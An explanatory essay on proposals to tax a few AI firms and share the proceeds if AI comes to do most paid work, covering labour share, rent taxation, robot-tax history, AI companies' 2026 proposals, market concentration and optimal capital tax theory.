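# Taxing a Few AI Firms to Share the Gains if AI Does Most Work

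## What is being proposed, and when would it be needed?

If artificial intelligence (AI) comes to do most of the work that employers now pay people for, income will move from wages to the owners of the AI, and perhaps to the owners of a few companies. One proposal is to tax those companies and pay the money out to everyone. The tax would fall on AI firms, meaning companies that earn their money mainly by building AI models or supplying the computing the models run on.

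Some proposals would tax AI firms' profits, while others would tax their shares, their AI output, or the chips and data centres behind it. Some would pay out the money as cash, and others would build up a public wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund whose returns go to the public. Economists, politicians and, more recently, the heads of AI firms have proposed versions. Almost all are meant for a future economy in which AI does most of the work.

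### Six premises

The argument for the tax has six premises. A reader can accept some and reject others, so the list below gives each one separately, along with the later question that examines it.

1. AI does most paid work. The later questions take this as given, since without it there is little reason for a special tax. How far off it was in late 2026 comes at the end, below.

2. Wages shrink as a share of all income. This does not follow automatically. Machines took over a great deal of human work in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and whole new industries then hired people, as the economists Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, recount. The premise needs AI to take the new jobs as well, or to push down the pay in them. The evidence comes under *Would the gains from AI end up with a few firms?*

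3. Taxes on work bring in less while more people need support. Growth pulls the other way: if AI makes the whole economy much larger, unchanged tax rates could bring in more money, a possibility that Bastani and Waldenström raise. See *What does tax theory say about taxing capital when wages shrink?*

4. The gains go to owners of capital, and mostly to the owners of a few firms. These are separate claims. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel have argued in a much-discussed essay that capital owners would take nearly everything. Even if they are right, competition among AI firms could push prices down and spread the gains across thousands of companies that use AI. Both claims belong to *Would the gains from AI end up with a few firms?*

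5. A few large firms are easy to find and to tax. Finding them may be the easy half. A government still has to choose something to charge (*What exactly could be taxed: profits, shares, tokens or chips?*), and the firms or their owners may leave (*Could the firms or their owners move out of reach, and which countries would collect?*). Past attempts give some evidence, under *What happens when governments tax robots and other automation?* and *Have governments taxed a few very profitable firms before?*

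6. The money goes out to everyone, and that is enough. Whether it is enough depends first on the sum per head (*How much money could it raise for each person?*). The owners may use their wealth to stop the law (*Would the owners block the tax?*). And people who all have money may go on competing for fame or the best address (*Would status and fame take the place of money?*).

### Labour share, tax base, rent and incidence

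The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest, made up of profits, interest and income from property, is the capital share. If a country earns $100 and $60 of it goes to wages, salaries and benefits, its labour share is 60%.

A tax base is the income, spending or property on which a government charges a tax, and wages are the main one in many countries. The United States is an extreme case, with about three quarters of federal revenue coming from labour, according to Korinek and Lockwood's *The future of tax policy* (2026). Payroll taxes, which employers and workers pay on wages, supply about 36% of federal revenue. The individual income tax supplies another 49%, and roughly four fifths of that, or 39% of federal revenue, comes from wages and retirement income. Because these figures include pensions, which would not disappear as soon as jobs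 did, the share that depends directly on current pay is somewhat smaller than three quarters.

Wages are easy to tax because there are a lot of them, and employers report them and withhold the tax before paying workers. Owners of capital can more easily delay or reduce their tax. A shareholder can put off tax on a gain by not selling, and a multinational can book its profit in a low-tax country without moving any real activity there, a practice called profit shifting.

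If American wages halved and nothing else changed, the federal government would lose about three eighths of its revenue. In practice, much of the lost pay would become profit, which the government also taxes, so the actual loss would depend on how lightly it taxes profit. In countries that rely on a value-added tax, a broad tax on spending, revenue would hold up for as long as people had money to spend.

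Taxing profit instead could discourage investment, because people need some profit to make an investment worth its risk. Economists call that minimum the normal return. Any profit above it is rent, which can come from market power or from a scarce resource. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and its investors could earn 8% a year elsewhere at the same risk. The normal return is $8 million a year. If the centre makes $30 million a year in profit, the other $22 million is rent. A government that takes half the rent collects $11 million and leaves the investors $19 million, which is more than they could earn elsewhere, so they would still build.

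Now take a weaker project that costs the same and earns $10 million. A tax of half of all profit leaves $5 million, less than the investors could get elsewhere, so they drop it. A tax of half the rent takes $1 million and leaves $9 million, so the project goes ahead. For this reason Korinek and Lockwood want governments to get better at taxing rents, though they concede that telling rent from normal return is hard in practice. AI probably makes it harder. If investors back ten AI firms and nine fail, the prospect of the survivor's enormous profit may be what made backing all ten worthwhile. An excess profits tax applies only to profit above a set normal level, and a one-off version is a windfall tax.

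The incidence of a tax is who ends up poorer because of it, regardless of who pays it on paper. If a state charged AI firms one cent for every thousand words their chatbots wrote, the firms would send the money, but if they all raised their prices by a cent, their customers would bear the tax. A tax on rent is harder to pass on. A firm that already charges its most profitable price has nothing to gain from changing it when the state takes half of the rent, so the shareholders bear the loss. A plan to move money from the owners of AI firms to everybody else works only if those owners bear the tax.

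### From the robot tax to the AI firms' own proposals

The idea reached a parliament in 2017 as a robot tax, meaning a tax on machines that replace workers or the removal of a tax break for them. That January the legal affairs committee, with Mady Delvaux as its rapporteur, published the European Parliament's *REPORT with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The committee's argument already included most of the six premises. It feared that robots might take over much of human work without replacing the lost jobs, that welfare and pension systems would suffer if the tax base did not change, and that wealth might become concentrated among a minority. It wanted lawmakers to examine a tax on the work a robot does, or a fee for using and maintaining one, to fund support and retraining for people who lost their jobs.

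On 16 February the full Parliament passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, but removed the robot tax, as Prodhan (2017) reported for Reuters. The robot makers' federation welcomed the decision, arguing that such a tax would have hurt competitiveness and employment, and that robots create jobs by raising productivity. Delvaux said her colleagues had refused an open debate.

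Bill Gates, a founder of Microsoft, took up the idea in the same week. *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers* (Morris, 2017) reports his argument that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays income tax on it, so a robot that does the same job should be taxed at a similar level. Gates wanted to spend the money on retraining, and was content for the tax to slow automation down a little. William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, later called this "a really bad idea" in the GovAI seminar *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale could not see what would count as a robot. If it is any labour-saving technology, then washing machines and Microsoft Windows are robots too. Governments also mostly subsidise investment, so a robot tax would work against their own subsidies. The Gates plan has a further weakness in an economy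 where AI does most work, because retraining helps only if there are other jobs for people to go to.

In *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed taxing ownership instead of machines (Altman, 2021). Every company above a certain size would pay 2.5% of its market value each year in its own shares, which is known as an equity tax. Private landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars. An American Equity Fund would distribute the proceeds, in cash and shares, to every citizen over 18. Altman preferred shares to a profits tax because companies can disguise, defer or offshore their profits, and because citizens with shares would want the companies to do well.

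Altman estimated that each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year after a decade. He started from $50 trillion of company value and $30 trillion of land, assumed that both would double, and subtracted 15% because the tax itself would lower prices. That leaves $136 trillion, and 2.5% of it, shared among 250 million people, comes to $13,600 each. The doubling of company value assumed only average historical growth, with no AI boom. The tax also fell on all large companies, so it did not depend on the gains going to AI firms.

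Gale liked the aim of making everybody an owner but worried that the tax would be hard to administer, because people would shift money into assets it left out, such as gold, art and yachts. Altman told the same seminar that the essay's technological predictions deserved to be taken seriously but that its economic and policy ones were "probably bad". Gale answered "I don't know" when asked what governments should do if labour income fell to zero.

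In 2026 AI firms began to ask for changes to the tax system. In January Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay that called for progressive taxation, either general or aimed at AI companies' outsize profits. According to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026), Amodei warned the world's billionaires that if they did not back a good version of the tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". Kahn noted that Anthropic and most other companies that only built AI models were then losing a great deal of money. A tax on their profits would have raised almost nothing that year.

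OpenAI followed on 6 April with a 13-page paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree* that it proposed moving the tax base away from payrolls and wages and towards corporate income and capital gains. It also proposed a public wealth fund, with AI companies supplying part of the first money. OpenAI gave no tax rate and described its ideas as early and exploratory. A month earlier, Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, had made a similar proposal to tax capital gains like wages and use the money to exempt Americans who earn under $100,000 from federal income tax. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace dismissed the OpenAI paper as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism".

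The suspicion is reasonable, because a company gives up nothing by endorsing a tax with no rate or date. But by May 2026 the idea also had supporters with no stake in AI firms. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* listed Senator Elizabeth Warren, who wanted new taxes on wealth and data centres. Others supported payouts but not the tax. Elon Musk called for federal cheques for everyone, and expected robots to bring enough growth to prevent inflation. Jeff Bezos thought the bottom half of earners should pay no federal income tax, and that doubling his own taxes would not help a teacher in Queens.

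### Late 2026

AI is still nowhere near doing most paid work, and employment has not collapsed. In April Lichtenberg cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI was cutting roughly 16,000 American jobs a month, or about 190,000 a year, in a country with about 160 million jobs.

The labour share is a more awkward case, because it has been falling. In the US business sector outside farming, it fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). In the second quarter it fell to 52.8%, a record low that Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve cited in a November speech (EconoTimes, *US labor share of national income falls to record low*, 2026). Barr dated the start of the decline to 2001. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows that the share in the third quarter was 1.6% lower than a year before, a drop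 of just under one percentage point.

AI explains little of this fall, most of which came before anyone used AI at scale. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, the chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, holds that even the recent gains in productivity predate AI. The size of the fall also depends on the measure. The American series counts the cost of worn-out equipment as part of the capital share. On that measure, a firm that produces $100 of output, pays its workers $55 and wears out $10 of machinery has a labour share of 55%. If the $10 is subtracted first, since the owners cannot spend it, the share is 55 out of 90, or 61%. Bastani and Waldenström used the second method for a group of rich countries and found labour shares of 70 to 90% in 1995 and much the same in 2021. The share fell in the United States but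 appears to have risen in France, Italy and the United Kingdom.

The tax is meant for an economy in which AI does most work, which has not happened yet, so its supporters need to say what would show that it had. Altman proposed passing the law early but applying the full 2.5% rate only once the economy had grown by half. Growth is a poor signal, since an economy can grow by half while wages keep pace. Unemployment would miss a world in which people keep their jobs but are paid less and less. Labour's share of income tracks the concern about workers' income most closely, but a trigger set at 55% of US business income would already have been met, even though people still do most of the paid work.

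## Would the gains from AI end up with a few firms?

The gains from AI would end up with a few firms only if income moved from wages to the owners of capital and a few AI firms collected most of that capital income. Either could happen without the other. For example, one AI firm could become hugely profitable in a country where most people still had jobs.

### From wages to capital

Trammell and Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025) that nearly all income would end up with capital. They begin with the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow across generations because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. The savings of the rich pay for machines, and as long as machines need people to work them, each extra machine adds less output than the one before, while each worker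 becomes more valuable. Saving by the rich therefore lowered returns and raised wages, and capital's share of income in developed countries stayed between about 20% and 40%.

They expect AI and robots to break this link. They define full automation as having plenty of machines that could make every good and service, or a close substitute for it. People might still work, and might even earn high wages, but production would not need them. An extra robot would then be about as useful as the last one, because it would not need a person to work with it. Owners could keep adding robots without lowering the return on each one, and their share of income would rise towards 100%.

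The argument depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. Suppose wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines. If firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5, and capital's income shrinks relative to labour's because the extra machines don't make up for their lower relative cost. If firms use 20% more, the elasticity is about 2, and capital's income grows by about 9% relative to labour's. At an elasticity of 1, the ratio between the two incomes doesn't change.

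If the elasticity σ is constant, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ), where K/L is capital per worker. As capital per worker grows, capital's share of income falls if σ is below 1 and rises towards 100% if σ is above 1. The table applies the formula to an economy in which capital starts with 40% of income.

| Elasticity | Capital's share with 4 times the capital per worker | With 100 times | With 10,000 times |
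| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 14% | under 1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1.25 | 47% | 63% | 81% |
| 2 | 57% | 87% | 99% |

If the elasticity is only a little above 1, capital's share would rise slowly. At 1.25, capital per worker has to grow a hundredfold before capital's share reaches 63%, which would take 66 years if capital per worker doubled every decade. Trammell and Patel expect it to grow much faster, because robots would build more robots.

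Past data cannot settle the matter, because the prediction is about what happens once people no longer help to make the machines. Trammell and Patel themselves cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which suggests that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Trammell later said on Patel's podcast that in a sense nobody has fully automated anything yet. Capital accounts for only about half of the value of American computers and electronics across the whole supply chain, since people still help to make the machines that make the machines.

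### Would labour keep a share?

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepted that AI might make it easy to replace workers, but thought Trammell and Patel were too quick to conclude that a rising capital share would reach 100%. Labour's share would vanish only if there were no task left at which hiring a person made sense, or if capital grew without limit. Growth without limit requires new machines to go on paying for themselves however many already exist. If savers wanted 3% a year for postponing their spending, and AI hardware lost 30% of its value each year as better hardware appeared, new machines would have to earn 33% a year for ever. If the return fell below that, investors would only replace what had worn out, and capital's share might settle at 60% or 70%.

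The point about hardware losing value is weaker than it looks. A chip loses 30% of its value in a year when the same computing costs 30% less to buy. The owner of $100 worth of chips has lost $30, but the next $100 buys about 43% more computing than the last. If prices kept falling like that, each new dollar of investment would eventually clear the 33% hurdle, as long as a unit of computing never became almost worthless. Albrecht also mentions land, which nobody can make more of. That limit is real but probably distant, because Trammell and Patel put the share of world income that goes to natural resources at about 5%, with few signs of a rise.

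A government that relies on taxing wages would have a problem well before labour's share of income fell to zero. Workers might still be fine, because if that share fell from 60% to 30% while output tripled, their total pay would rise by half. Albrecht also worries that a tax on capital would cut the wages of people who still had jobs, a question tax theorists have studied at length.

The technology writer Ben Thompson, in *AI and the Human Condition*, doubts that human work will run out. Farming employed about 81% of Americans in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later, as new jobs replaced the old ones. AI might do the new jobs as well, so Thompson relies instead on the idea that people will pay for some things because a person made them.

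There is some evidence for it. Alex Imas, the director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, told Patel about an experiment in which people put real money on an art print. When there was only one copy, they valued it far more if a person had made it than if AI had. When there were 500 copies, they valued the human print much less, but the AI print's value did not change. People seem to have been paying for a connection with one artist. This fits poorly with Thompson's favourite example, podcasting, where one host talks to an enormous audience. It fits better with Imas's example of a doctor who delivers the diagnosis in person after machines have done everything else.

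No one knows how much people would spend on such work. Trammell imagined a Mongolian economist in 1400 who wrongly predicts that, once food, horses and yurts are plentiful, people will spend all their money on singers. Machines instead brought thousands of new things to buy, and singers still get a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same to happen again but admits that it might not. If people tired of machine-made goods faster than the machines multiplied, spending would shift to human work, and labour's share might hold up or even rise. Something somewhat similar has happened in computing, where the number of transistors in the world has grown enormously while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen. But Patel noted that renting an H100, an older Nvidia chip, cost more in 2026 than three years earlier. For now, people are finding new uses for computing faster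 than suppliers can add it.

The demand for human company that Thompson describes can also support wages only up to a point, because it applies to what people consume, while robots can do all the work of building data centres and factories. Labour's share of income therefore cannot exceed the share of income that people consume, multiplied by the fraction of that consumption they spend on human work. If people consumed 30% of all income and spent half of that on human services, while owners reinvested the other 70%, labour would get 15%. Patel gives the example of Mark Zuckerberg, who hires martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares.

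Thompson also asked whether it would matter who owned the robots if everyone could have everything. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *Dos Capital* that however far prices fall, someone with no wages and no capital can't pay them. Thompson further complained that the worry is mostly about having less than other people. That complaint concerns status more than money, and *Would status and fame take the place of money?* covers it.

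Mowshowitz agreed that the conclusion follows from the premises ("This is basic math") but disputed the premises, several of which Trammell and Patel had left unstated. The premises are that humans survive and do well, that humans rather than AI systems own most of the capital, that the law protects fortunes of any size, and that a government can still collect taxes. Mowshowitz doubted most of these. He argued, for instance, that if the law let AI systems own property, they would be the best investors and would end up with nearly all of it.

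These doubts about the forecast are serious, but they do not favour one tax over another, because a government that could not protect property from AI systems could hardly collect a tax on it. If the assumptions hold, Mowshowitz thinks wealth would be so great that a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable, and that voters who were still in charge would tax extreme fortunes heavily. So the future that Trammell and Patel fear requires owners whose property is completely safe and a government that chooses not to tax them. Trammell and Patel propose a steep worldwide tax on capital, which raises the question of who could enforce it.

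### From capital to a few firms

This doesn't mean that AI firms would be the main winners. Trammell and Patel take no view on which companies would gain most, and they say in a footnote that the profits from a new technology mostly go to the owners of whatever it works with, not to its developers. They give the example of railways, where most of the resulting growth went to people who bought and sold the goods that trains carried.

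The gains from AI could end up with a few firms because a developer pays most of its costs before it has any customers, as Korinek and Vipra (2024) explained in *Concentrating Intelligence*. The computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023, and spending on training had been roughly tripling each year. Once a model exists, it costs little to serve one more customer, and the same model can edit text, plan a holiday or find errors in code. A developer with many customers can therefore have a lower training cost per customer than a small rival. As training costs rise, the market has room for fewer developers, unless it grows just as fast.

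Korinek and Vipra compared AI with internet platforms in the 2000s, where many companies lost money for years until one or a few survivors could charge what they liked. Network effects, which helped the platforms, matter less for AI, since one person gets little benefit from another person's use of the same chatbot. But unlike the platforms, AI developers can use their own models to write code and do research, so the developer with the best model can build its next one faster, and its lead may widen.

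The supply of chips is even more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips. Companies have also been joining up along the supply chain. The large cloud companies invested in the leading AI developers, often in return for the developers' business. In late 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

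But the market for models had become more crowded. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed it. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Users who compared the two best models preferred the leader's answer only about 55% of the time. Meta, which earns its money from advertising, let other companies download its models for free. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92% in under 20 months, and observers thought the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

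Suppose an insurer pays a person $100 to process a claim, and an AI model can do the job with $5 of computing. A company with the only good model could charge nearly $100. If two companies had equally good models, each would undercut the other until the price was close to $5, and the insurer would save about $95. If insurers also competed, much of that saving would reach their customers as lower premiums. The worker loses the $100 in every case, so wages can fall a great deal without AI companies making large profits.

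Spreading the profit over more companies would not spread it over many more people, though. If it moved from an AI developer's shareholders to an insurer's, most of it would stay within the richest tenth of American households. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. Ownership of private companies is usually even more concentrated, and those companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Anthropic sold shares to the public only in November 2026, after five years when small investors could not buy them directly.

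### Profits in late 2026

Accounts for the autumn of 2026 show the profit going to the chipmaker, NVIDIA. In the quarter to 25 October, it earned net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion, about twice as much as a year earlier. Its operating income, the profit before tax and financial items, was $77.5 billion, or 67% of revenue.

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and a net loss of $23.3 billion in its third quarter, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of that loss was an accounting charge on the company's financing. Its operating result is fairer to compare with Nvidia's. That was a loss of $567 million, or about 3 cents on each dollar of revenue, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

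The loss was small, and Anthropic had made an operating profit the quarter before. It was also paying in 2026 for models it would sell later. Building models could therefore still be lucrative, but the figures suggest that most of what customers pay for AI goes to the suppliers of computing. AP reported that Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, about a year's revenue at the third quarter's pace. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected payments that the total leaves out.

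Commitments on this scale keep newcomers out, which supports Korinek and Vipra's fear that the market has room for very few firms. But these commitments have not fixed the ranking of the companies already in the market. Anthropic was fourth in Korinek and Vipra's 2024 ranking, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times its revenue for the same period of 2025.

Nvidia's position may not last either. It told investors to expect its gross margin (the share of sales left after direct production costs) to fall from almost 75% to between 71% and 72% in the next quarter. Google makes its own AI chips, and Amazon and Microsoft have been designing theirs. In August 2026 Thompson warned that Nvidia was finding new ways for its customers to raise money, which ties its profits to their ability to keep borrowing. AiSeek's *NVIDIA posts record $115.8 billion in revenue* (2026) also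 mentions an accounting investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, though any correction would have to be extraordinarily large to close a gap of $78 billion a quarter.

### What a tax on model developers would miss

A profits tax on companies that build AI models would miss Nvidia. Extending it to suppliers of computing would include Nvidia, which gets about 93% of its revenue from data centres. The tax would still leave out companies that do a lot of AI work but earn most of their money elsewhere. Google develops leading models and the chips to run them, but its revenue comes mainly from advertising, and Meta gave its models away partly because advertising revenue covered the cost. A narrow tax would also give AI developers a reason to join larger companies. Some have already done so without the tax. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection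 AI's staff, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with other small developers.

The biggest omission from a tax on a few AI developers would be the companies that use AI. If competition keeps the price of AI low, most of the money that used to go to wages will become profit or lower prices in insurance, retail, transport and other industries, where the tax cannot reach it.

A narrow tax would be well targeted if one developer used its own models to pull far ahead of the rest and could then charge what it liked. But a general tax on very high profits would also apply to that developer, and nobody would have to predict which one it would be. Trammell made a similar argument on the podcast. He would have the government raise money through a broad tax and buy shares for everybody, and he hoped that no populist plan would instead seize "some particular company that everyone happens to know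 about". Patel asked what would happen to a scheme built on Anthropic if Anthropic became worthless and some robotics company took over. A broad tax has a drawback, though, because it can also fall on the normal return to investment, which would do more harm if AI makes growth depend more on investment than it does today.

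## What does tax theory say about taxing capital when wages shrink?

A broad tax on profit also falls on the normal return, and for decades many economists thought the best long-run tax on that return was zero. They had in mind an economy in which machines make workers more productive and taxes on wages pay for most of government. If AI did most of the work, only part of their argument would still hold.

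### The case for a zero rate

Chamley (1986), *Optimal Taxation of Capital Income in General Equilibrium with Infinite Lives*, models an economy of people who live forever, which economists usually interpret as families who care about their descendants. It finds that the best long-run tax on capital income is zero. Judd (1985), *Redistributive taxation in a simple perfect foresight model*, had reached the same conclusion for an economy of capitalists, who own all the capital and do no work, and workers, who spend all their pay. In that economy, even a government that cared only about workers would eventually stop taxing capital income.

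The reason is that the tax lowers wages. Capitalists in these models save until the return after tax just makes up for waiting to spend their money, say, 4% a year. If the government takes half of the return, they let their capital run down until it earns 8% before tax and 4% after. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. In the long run, capitalists still get their 4%, and workers lose more in wages than the tax pays out to them.

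This is Albrecht's worry about people who still have jobs, and it applies only while machines depend on human labor. Once robots can make more robots without human help, an extra robot doesn't raise wages, so taxing its owner doesn't lower them.

The other part of the argument doesn't depend on wages. A tax on the return to saving compounds, so it falls most heavily on people who wait longest to spend. Suppose savings earn 5% a year and the government takes 40% of that, leaving 3%. The last column of the table shows the sales tax that would leave the saver just as badly off.

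| Years before spending | $100 grows to, without the tax | $100 grows to, with the tax | Equivalent sales tax |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $105 | $103 | 2% |
| 10 | $163 | $134 | 21% |
| 30 | $432 | $243 | 78% |
| 50 | $1,147 | $438 | 162% |

A lasting tax on capital income can act like a sales tax that rises over time, such as 2% on next year's groceries and 162% on groceries in fifty years, which few people would choose. In *Taxing Capital Income*, Kehoe, Chari and Atkeson relaxed Chamley's assumptions one at a time and found that the optimal long-run tax rate on capital income was still zero.

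### The challenge to the zero rate

Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, found that the zero tax rate on capital doesn't follow from Chamley's and Judd's models. Both men had assumed that the economy settles into an ordinary steady state, but it may never do so.

The best tax on capital depends on how savers react to news of a future tax. Economists measure this with the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which is high if people readily put off spending when saving pays better. If it is below 1, capitalists who hear that taxes will rise feel poorer and save more now. The extra capital raises wages and tax revenue for years, so the government does best to keep promising higher taxes. In one of Straub and Werning's examples, the annual tax approaches about 85% of capitalists' wealth, and capital takes around 200 years to shrink to its lowest workable level.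 They add that most economists consider an elasticity below 1 more plausible.

If the elasticity is above 1, the tax falls to zero, but it can take centuries to drop below 1% of wealth. A 1% tax on wealth is still heavy, since it takes a quarter of a 4% return.

At exactly 1, a case economists call log utility, the two reactions cancel out and capitalists save the same fraction whatever they expect. The best tax then settles at 1 − β of wealth a year, where β is the weight people give to next year's well-being compared with this year's. If β is 0.95, the tax is 5%.

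Chamley's model caps the tax rate. He dismissed as "absurd" the possibility that a government would want to tax at the cap forever, but Straub and Werning proved that it would if the elasticity is below 1 and the government starts with enough debt. They also answered the point about compounding. The damage grows with each extra year of the tax, but the damage per dollar raised stays finite however long the tax lasts, so there may be no date when the government should stop.

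I would not set a tax rate by either result, and governments don't plan taxes two centuries ahead. In *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, Sanchirico (2020) argued that both extremes come from an oddity in the mathematics of infinity that matters little for actual policy. Diamond and Saez called the zero results irrelevant to policy in *The Case for a Progressive Tax* (2011) and recommended taxing income from capital. The compounding in the table is still a real drawback and a reason to keep the rate moderate, but it doesn't show that the rate should be zero.

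### Rent and the reward for risk

A tax on rent avoids that problem because it leaves the normal return untaxed. Taxing only the rent is hard, but in theory a cash-flow tax does it, as Korinek and Lockwood explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). Under this tax, a company deducts the whole cost of an investment in the year it pays for it, gets no deduction for interest, and then pays tax on everything the investment brings in.

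If the $100 million data centre is in a country with a 50% cash-flow tax, the deduction saves the owners $50 million in tax, so they put in only $50 million of their own. They keep half of the income, so their percentage return is the same as with no tax. The government has in effect bought the other half. If the centre earns a normal return of 8%, the government gets $4 million a year on its $50 million, no more than it could have earned elsewhere at the same risk. If the centre earns 30%, the government gets $15 million a year, of which $11 million is its share of the rent.

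An excess profits tax can overtax investors if it ignores the firms that fail. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI firms, expecting nine to fail and one to be worth $11 billion a year later. Their expected return on the full $10 billion is 10%, slightly above a normal return of 8%. A tax applied only to the surviving firm would exempt a normal return of $80 million on its $1 billion and treat the other $9.92 billion of profit as excess. At a rate of 50%, the tax would take almost $5 billion, leaving the investors with about $6 billion of the $10 billion they put in. Investors who expected this tax would not have funded any of the ten firms.

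A 50% cash-flow tax would leave them with their 10% return. The government would refund $5 billion when the ten firms spent their money and collect $5.5 billion from the survivor. But the refund would include $500 million for each of the nine firms that failed, and Korinek and Lockwood concede that treating gains and losses alike is difficult in practice. It would be particularly awkward with AI firms, because they can spend more than they earn for years, and voters who wanted to tax the AI boom would first see the government sending these firms money.

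Some rents are easier to identify because they come from things nobody can make more of, such as land, radio spectrum and satellite orbits. Korinek and Lockwood add certain datasets that nobody could collect again. The known deposits of rare earths, which chipmakers need, also look fixed, but companies find more when searching is profitable. A government can also reduce monopoly profit without a tax, by using competition law to force prices down.

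A government that can't tell rent from other returns to capital has to tax both at the same rate. Korinek and Lockwood show that if it also can't tax spending as heavily as it would like, the best single rate is higher than it would be without rent, and rises as ownership of the sources of rent becomes more unequal. So the difficulty of separating the two doesn't justify leaving capital untaxed. They also expect the effort of separating them to become more worthwhile as wages shrink, since capital's share of output, now only about a third, would grow.

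### How much a tax on wages could still raise

In the rest of their paper, Korinek and Lockwood consider what a government should tax as AI takes over more work. In their model, people differ in productivity and starting wealth, and the government pays everyone the same amount. They distinguish a post-labour stage, in which wages have shrunk but people still consume most output, from a later stage in which AI systems produce most output and use a growing share of it.

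Wages drop out in both, because there is a ceiling on what a tax on them can raise. Let α be the capital share and ε the elasticity of labour supply, roughly the percentage by which people cut their hours when their take-home pay falls by 1%. If the tax rate is τ, people supply labour in proportion to (1 − τ)^ε. In the model, output changes in proportion to labour raised to the power 1 − α, and wages are a constant fraction 1 − α of output. Revenue is therefore proportional to

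τ × (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)),

which is largest when τ = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)). Multiplying that rate by the labour share gives the ceiling on revenue as a share of output:

(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

With ε = 0.5 the ceiling falls like this.

| Capital share | Labour share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most it can raise, as a share of output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35% | 65% | 75% | 49% |
| 60% | 40% | 83% | 33% |
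| 90% | 10% | 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

Federal, state and local governments in the US together collect about 25% of output in tax. By this formula, a tax on wages could no longer raise that much once the labour share fell below about 29%. Even at that share, it would take a tax rate of 87.5%, far higher than any government would set.

The ceiling on wage tax revenue is a share of output, though, and Korinek and Lockwood expect output to grow dramatically. If output grew tenfold while the labour share fell to 10%, the ceiling would be worth 95% of today's entire output. A government could then pay for everything it does now from a fairly modest tax on wages. But it could not use that tax to share out most of the gains, because nearly all of them would have gone to people whose income isn't wages.

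The formula also treats all work alike, but AI may replace office workers before plumbers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) models this case. In the model, the government wants to help manual workers, who earn less than cognitive workers, but it has to stop cognitive workers from cutting their hours to qualify for the same help. AI lowers a lawyer's pay relative to a plumber's, so the lawyer would have to work longer than before to earn a plumber's income, and cutting hours to qualify becomes less attractive. In the paper's base case, the government should therefore tax ordinary machines and subsidise AI. Taxing AI becomes worthwhile only when cognitive workers start to consider moving into manual jobs.

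That result counts against taxing AI now, but we can infer little from it about an economy with hardly any work of either kind. Models of robot taxes, covered in *What happens when governments tax robots and other automation?*, mostly concern this same transition period.

### Taxing spending while people do the spending

In the post-labour stage, Korinek and Lockwood would tax what people spend. A constant tax on spending has the same effect as a tax on wages plus a one-off levy on all existing wealth. For example, a 25% tax on spending is equivalent to a 20% tax on wages plus a 20% levy, since either way a person with $125 can buy $100 of goods. When wages disappear, the spending tax has the same effect as the levy alone.

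Unlike a tax on capital income, a tax on spending does not compound. Someone who waits thirty years to spend pays the same 25% as someone who spends today, so the tax does not discourage saving. In the model, a government that taxes the normal return can always make some people better off and nobody worse off by replacing that tax with a higher tax on spending. The proof requires that people can borrow freely and that their relative earning power doesn't change over time. Neither condition holds today, but the second would matter less if nobody earned much from work.

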